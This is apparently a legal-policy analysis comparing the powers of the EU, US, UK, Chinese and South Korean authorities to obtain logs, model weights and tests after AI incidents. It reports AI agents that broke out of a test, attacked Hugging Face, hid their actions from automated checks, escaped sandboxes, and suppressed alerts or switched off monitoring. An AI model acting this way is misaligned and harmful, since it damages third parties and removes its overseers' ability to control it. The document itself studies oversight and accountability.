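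In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures against a provider before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It needs evidence that appears to show an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission might be able to order a provider to stop deleting logs, but the power exists to prevent damage, not to preserve evidence. A company could also challenge the power itself by arguing that only the legislators can create it. The Act's chapter on model providers doesn't mention interim measures, and the Commission introduced them in a regulation about procedures.

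Compliance Hub lists refusing access to a model among the grounds for a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. For the AI systems it supervises directly, the AI Office can also impose a daily penalty to force a company to submit to an inspection, up to 5% of average daily turnover. For the same company that is

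$$0.05 \times \frac{€20 \text{ billion}}{365} \approx €2.7 \text{ million a day}.$$

The rules on models do not set a daily fine, which would put more pressure on a company whose main aim is to delay an investigation than a one-off fine years later.

### An unreleased model that causes harm

If an American developer tests an unreleased research model, and the model's agents break out and damage another company's systems in Paris, the Commission first has to show that the Act applies. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before the developer places them on the market or puts them into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

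In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Some legal experts disagree.

The wording favours the developer. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially for the first time, and a developer whose agents escape has not supplied anything. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research before release, so even if the exemption ended, the Commission would have to explain why Article 92 covered this one. The exception for real-world testing probably doesn't help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and this developer meant the test to stay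 closed.

The Commission can reply that Article 2(8) exempts an activity, and that breaking into someone else's servers is not research or testing in any ordinary sense. Some duties also begin before release. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. It would be odd if the Act required this notice but covered nothing else that happens to the model during development. The developer could still answer that this duty is a narrow exception.

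No court has ruled on the question, and it is unclear what evidence the Commission could obtain if it won. The exemption might end only when the model escaped, in which case the Commission could obtain evidence about the attack but perhaps not about the training that taught the model to cheat. The Commission has also not explained how large an effect on the EU market has to be.

A safer route for the Commission is through the developer's other models. A company that sells an advanced model in the EU has to assess and reduce that model's systemic risks, so the Commission can ask how the company secures and monitors its tests, and use the incident as evidence of poor practice. A small share of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on the EU market, the exemption would be a much weaker defence for those agents, but other agents did most of the damage.

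If the Act applies, employee-level access could be of very little use, because a developer may cut off its own staff's access to a dangerous model, as OpenAI did. The regulation partly provides for this, because the access it allows "is not limited to" what employees have. If the Act does not apply, the police can still investigate the break-in as a crime, and the victim has its own logs.

### What the Commission has done so far

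OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect a few days after that report. It first used them in late August 2026, when it sent two sets of formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data.

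In October the Commission formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the incidents because it considered their voluntary answers insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which cites Euronews. An evaluation to check compliance may follow, but Article 92 allows one only when information gathered under Article 91 falls short, so a poor answer to an informal question isn't enough.

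Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, quoted in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The sources suggest that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By early December, nobody had publicly reported an Article 92 evaluation of any model.

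The AI Office escalates this slowly deliberately, because it prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" and treats formal powers as a fallback. That approach may well improve companies' practices, but it is poorly suited to investigating an incident. Five months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still reading answers to its questions, while the small team from METR and Redwood had finished in August.

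### The Digital Services Act and Grok

The Commission has stronger and better-tested powers over very large online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, it can inspect a platform's premises, copy its records and require explanations of its algorithms. It can also order access to databases and require the company to keep documents. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the staff who enforce that law had years of experience from competition cases and opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect.

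Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform. Earlier that month, before deciding whether to open a case, the Commission had ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. It has no comparable express power to order companies to preserve evidence in their role as providers of general-purpose models.

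The Commission could act against X because Grok was part of a very large platform. It could not have used the same law against a similar image generator offered only as a small stand-alone app. The Digital Omnibus narrows this difference by letting the AI Office inspect premises and order retention under the AI Act too. It also bans AI systems that make such images, from 2 December 2026. But the Commission needs the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other. If the AI Office opened its own case over Grok, X could make it ask again for documents already in the Commission's files.

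### Where the powers run out

Authorities can't obtain logs that nobody kept. From December 2027, the provider of a new high-risk hiring tool that has no logs will be in breach of the Act, and an authority can fine the provider without learning why the tool failed. Providers of general-purpose models have no such logging duty, but those with the most capable models must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, under a provision quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission could argue that this requires them to preserve the relevant logs once they know of an incident, but the wording doesn't clearly cover the months before they know. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, but a provider that deletes text after 30 days will have destroyed almost all of it long before the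 period ends.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers any provider that places a system or model on the EU market, wherever it is based. However, the AI Office can enter only premises in the EU. Foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU who keeps a copy of the technical documentation, but the weights, transcripts and engineers usually stay in the United States or China. In practice, the Commission therefore has to make the company hand over the evidence by threatening it with a fine or the loss of the European market. That threat is strong, but the company's own government may forbid it to comply, much as the US government blocked testing bodies abroad for a time.

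The Commission can demand the weights, but it would also depend on the provider's computers to run them unless it had secure GPUs and engineers of its own. If it tests the model on the provider's machines, it has to know that the version there is the one that failed. Access to the hosting infrastructure lets it calculate a digest of the weights, but the Act does not require providers to record digests at the time of an incident, so there may be nothing to compare it with. Without a recorded digest, the Commission would have to score old transcripts against the version it received. Funding is also uncertain. The AI Office can reclaim its full costs when a system it supervises turns out to break the rules, but the articles on model evaluations have no such provision.

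Many ordinary accidents do not meet the conditions for using these powers. Replit's coding agent, which deleted a customer's database, was neither a high-risk system nor a general-purpose model. The loss of a single database is hardly a systemic risk to the EU, so authorities could not evaluate the underlying model on that ground. If the same accident happened in Europe in 2028, the agent's maker would probably have no duty under the Act to keep logs or report the incident, and the customer would have to rely on its contract or a lawsuit to find out what had happened.

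## Powers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Asia

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can make a developer open its model for testing on a timetable the Commission sets. No American regulator has a similar power. Three states have passed laws on the most advanced models, but these mostly require developers to publish and report information. For anything more, officials rely on subpoenas, Federal Trade Commission orders and lawsuits, which work well for obtaining existing records but less well for making a company run a new test.

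### Three state laws about reporting

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. This could fit on one page, and the developer does not have to attach a transcript. The largest developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the law applies to models that the EU's rules may not cover until release.

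SB 53 sets a retention period only for documents. A developer that redacts part of a document it publishes must keep the full text for five years.

Most failures would not count as critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. They often hid their actions from automated checks during a test of hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could dispute whether the incident was of the fourth kind.

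New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have helped investigators much more. It required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. An investigator could have rerun the developer's tests on the version of the model that failed and checked whether they should have caught the problem. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with wording modelled on California's law and appear to have removed the replication requirement.

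Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. An auditor might notice poor record-keeping before an accident, whereas an incident report is written only afterward. But a yearly audit by a private firm doesn't help an official who wants to test a model the week after it fails.

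California's law does not require inference logs to be kept or give officials the right to run a model, and the other two laws do not seem to do either.

### What a subpoena reaches

State attorneys general can demand evidence before they sue. California's attorney general can require documents, physical objects, written answers and sworn testimony, and can ask a court to enforce the demand. State attorneys general need only a plausible link to some law they enforce, so they can use these powers without an AI law.

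*Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), issued under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and announced in August, makes 16 requests of OpenAI. The company must produce all documents about the July break-in and the testing that led to it, and name every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. It must also preserve anything relevant. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must explain who destroyed it, when, how and why. That instruction could be useful for the agents' early messages, which disappeared from the package service when OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July.

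One request covers all materials relating to the unreleased model that took part, but it is unclear whether that includes the model's weights. The subpoena takes part of its definition of a document from the Federal Rules of Evidence, which treat numbers recorded in any manner as a recording, so the definition could cover weights, which are numbers. OpenAI could object that sending its most valuable secret to a state office in Montgomery would be disproportionate to a consumer-protection inquiry, and a court might well agree.

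The format would be a problem even if OpenAI complied. By default, OpenAI has to turn every document into page-sized images, with at most 1,000 in a folder. The 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation would come to about 3.5 million pages, at the two million tokens each assumed earlier. Each document has to come with a text file, so software could at least search the transcripts. Two terabytes of weights would fill more than a billion pages, and nobody could run the model from them. None of the 16 requests asks OpenAI to run a model or supply computing time.

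Prosecutors can more easily obtain one user's logs. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Criminal investigators who can show probable cause can also get a warrant to enter premises and seize computers. Federal law lets them order a communications provider to preserve records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a warrant or court order. It is doubtful whether this preservation power covers agents in a company's internal test, because the company is not carrying a customer's communications.

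### Federal Trade Commission orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices in most of the US economy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), it can issue a civil investigative demand only after its commissioners pass a resolution authorising it. The statute, reproduced by CounselStack, lets the FTC demand documents, physical things, written reports, answers to questions and oral testimony. The demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that conduct may have broken.

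An FTC rule quoted by the law firm Miller Canfield lets the agency require electronic media for "inspection, copying, testing, or sampling". On a natural reading, the FTC could make a developer hand over a copy of a model, which the agency could then test. But the rule doesn't require the developer to host those tests, so the FTC would need its own GPUs and engineers.

The FTC can also order a company to write a special report about its conduct. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they test and monitor companion chatbots. *Responding to Government's Civil Investigations* explains that courts can enforce these orders. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a demand that salt producers compile new reports on whether they were obeying a court decree. The FTC could cite that case to support an order that a developer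 search its logs and count a certain kind of failure. A demand for 2,995 new runs is harder to defend, because the company would have to produce new evidence about its model as well as report what it had done.

In October 2026 the FTC sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, as an agency spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, which relies on Axios's reporting. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath. The demands are likely to reveal much about what managers knew but less likely to establish why a model misbehaved.

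A settlement can require more than a demand can. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over its use of facial recognition, requires regular testing if the company uses such a system again. But the FTC gets this kind of testing at the end of a case, when it no longer needs the results as evidence.

### Court discovery

Once a lawsuit begins, each side can demand evidence from the other, a process called discovery. The federal rules let a party inspect, copy, test or sample the other side's documents, data and objects, and enter its premises to test an "object or operation" there. California's rules for its own courts are similar. Discovery is the general American tool that comes closest to what an incident investigator needs, although a judge can refuse requests that cost too much for what they would add.

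The copyright cases against OpenAI show how much a US court can make an AI company hand over. OpenAI wanted to search a sample of 20 million conversations itself and hand over only the results. Magistrate Judge Wang refused, and the district judge upheld her decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Two months later Wang ordered the company to produce a further 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. Those logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to block copied passages, so the publishers can see what the model produced without it. An incident investigator should also want the full logs rather than the company's selection, because the transcripts OpenAI first selected in the Hugging Face case covered only about 30% of the attack.

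Discovery can even cover why evidence is missing. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to turn over its in-house lawyers' messages about deleting data obtained from a pirate library. Bloomberg Law's *In Rare Move, OpenAI Must Share Lawyer Records* (2025) calls the order extraordinarily rare. OpenAI said it would appeal.

In the same litigation, the two sides argued about who should pay to run the model. In late 2024 OpenAI offered the publishers $15,000 worth of queries, with the two sides splitting the cost of any more. The New York Times estimated that it needed about $800,000 worth. For an agent whose runs cost $10 each, $15,000 buys 1,500 runs. If none of them fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 500. If $800,000 worth of runs produced no failures, that upper limit would fall to about one in 27,000.

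OpenAI also lent the publishers virtual machines (simulated computers on a larger server) to search its training data. In November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' work from one of these machines. The engineers recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or many of the file names, which made the files almost useless as evidence. The publishers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the work deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the publishers had requested. Anyone who investigates on a company's computers should copy the results elsewhere every day.

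The main drawback is time. The New York Times secured the 20 million conversations just over two years after filing suit. Courts also often keep such evidence confidential, so the public may never see it if the parties settle.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into security incidents involving OpenAI's models.

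The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of obstructing that inquiry. According to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents only in general terms. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these claims or on whether OpenAI broke the law.

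OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, the complaint alleges. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, by the state's count, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents when the suit began. If both counts use the same definition, OpenAI had publicly reported no more than a third of the incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the larger figure exceeds what outside researchers have found.

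*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's press release about the suit, refers to "at least 80 cyber incidents", but these were not necessarily attacks. The complaint refers to losses of control, and an agent can escape its sandbox without damaging anything. The gap also does not prove that OpenAI broke a reporting law, because SB 53 would not require a report of most such events. The complaint's heading cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

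One alleged incident could help show whether OpenAI's repairs worked. The complaint alleges that on 20 September, after the company had tightened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, according to the complaint, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. To establish whether the July failure had recurred, investigators would need the transcript, the monitor's alerts and probably the model. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Investigators would therefore also need to check whether an agent had interfered with the logs.

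OpenAI denies being secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and said the suit appears to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major lab has identified. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he promised to keep working constructively with the attorney general's office. The statement does not address the figure of 80 or the alleged gaps in the company's answers. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for some of those gaps, since full incident records could expose weaknesses that other organisations have not yet fixed. Companies also routinely negotiate the scope of a broad subpoena, and 47 days is a short time for those negotiations.

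If the state's account is accurate, California got less with a subpoena than METR and Redwood got by invitation, since they received full transcripts and interviewed staff. A company has more reason to open its files when it wants a credible outside report than when it expects a lawsuit, which gives it a reason to let its lawyers control everything it discloses.

The state gained the right to discovery by suing. It can now ask to test OpenAI's systems, and could also seek access to the research model that led the attack. OpenAI has encrypted that model's weights, and a judge would have to decide whether anyone could run it safely.

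The fines give OpenAI little reason to hurry. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000.$$

A court could count the violations differently and reach a far larger sum. The state also wants an injunction and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct. The injunction could matter most for future investigations if it required OpenAI to keep complete logs of its tests or let an outsider rerun them.

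### Evidence powers proposed in Congress

In September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta and 24 other attorneys general asked Congress to create a federal system for responding to AI incidents. According to his office, investigators would have a broad mandate and "direct access to books and records", and would publish their findings. Access to records would make it harder for a company to choose what investigators see. The published summary does not mention letting investigators run the models.

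The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy require a developer to hand over a system's code, training data and weights, and details of how it was trained. A developer that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill is about evaluating systems before they cause harm, but a department that already held the weights could start investigating an accident much sooner.

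### Ofcom and the AI Security Institute

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can compel tests, but only for some products. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can make a company generate information that doesn't yet exist. It can also watch the company's algorithms work in real time and see the results of a test it has ordered. If a chatbot built into a social network gave a child instructions for self-harm, Ofcom could have the company send the chatbot 2,995 similar messages. At 2,000 tokens per conversation and $10 per million tokens, the test would cost about $60.

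Ofcom can also interview staff, enter premises and commission a report from an outside expert at the company's expense. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ignoring a demand for information can be a crime.

These powers apply only to the services the Act covers, which are sites where users share content, search engines and pornography services. A chatbot that neither searches the web nor lets users share material can fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would still not cover a coding agent that wipes a customer's database, because no illegal content is involved.

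Ofcom's power to order companies to preserve data is even narrower. Since September 2025 it has been able to order services to keep information about a child's use of them when a coroner is investigating the child's death. For other harms, it relies mainly on the offence of destroying information it has already demanded, which does not cover logs deleted before the demand arrives.

The UK's data protection regulator can inspect AI systems that handle personal data, with a warrant if necessary, but getting a warrant takes time. In March 2018 the regulator announced that it would seek one to search Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook users' data. The public announcement gave the company four days' notice before the regulator entered its offices.

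The AI Security Institute has more technical skill than either regulator but none of their powers. It has no statutory right of access to a developer's logs, weights or staff, so after an incident it can only request access. The new National Agentic Security Unit has a budget for investigations, but that does not entitle it to a company's records.

### Inspections in China and South Korea

China's regulators have broad powers, worded in very general terms. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require providers to keep network logs and give inspectors the necessary technical and data support. The 2023 measures on generative AI also require providers to explain, on request, the source, size and type of their training data, how people labelled it, and how the algorithm works. "Necessary" technical support could plausibly include a working copy of the model and the computers to run it,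 and a company in China would be taking a risk if it disputed that reading. Chinese officials already test models before approving them for public release, mainly to check their answers to political questions.

Chinese police regulations from 2018 also let officers enter an internet company's offices and computer rooms and copy information. In July 2021, seven government agencies sent staff into the ride-hailing company Didi for a cybersecurity review, which ended a year later with a fine of about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). Regulators announced the violations they had found but not the underlying evidence, so outsiders could not check their reasoning. The generative AI measures do not apply to systems that a company has not yet offered to the public in China, so investigators would have to use other powers, such as those of the police, to examine them.

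South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. The science ministry can demand materials from a company and send officials to inspect records at its premises if it learns of or suspects a breach of certain duties. These duties concern the labelling of AI-generated content, the safety of models whose training took at least $10^{26}$ operations, and "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and lending. Providers of high-impact AI must keep documents that show what they did to make it safe, but these documents could describe the safeguards in detail without recording what the system did when it failed.

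The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and plans to investigate during that time only in grave cases, such as deaths. The largest fine in the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The 2,995 long agent runs discussed earlier would cost an estimated $30,000, so even a company able to settle the question by experiment might find it cheaper to pay the fine instead.

### The powers compared

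The table includes the EU for comparison. "Arguable" means that the wording could cover the item but does not mention it.

| Authority or tool | Logs | Weights | On-site entry | Preservation orders | Compelled testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, general-purpose models | Yes, if the provider kept them | Yes | No express power | No express power | Yes, at a speed the Commission sets |
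| EU AI Office, systems built on the company's own model | Yes | Arguable | Yes, within the EU | Yes | Access to the system |
| US state attorney general's subpoena | Yes | Arguable | No | The subpoena can include a duty to preserve | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes | Arguable | No | A demand can include a duty to preserve | The agency can test what it receives |
| US court discovery | Yes | Yes, if the judge finds it proportionate | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | The other side can test, and the judge can divide the cost |
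| Ofcom, covered online services | Yes | Arguable | Yes | After a child's death | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | By consent | By consent | By consent | No | By consent |
| China, public AI services | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Standing duty to keep network logs | Arguable, as technical support |
| South Korea, science ministry | Yes, if the company kept them | Arguable | Yes | No express power | No express power |
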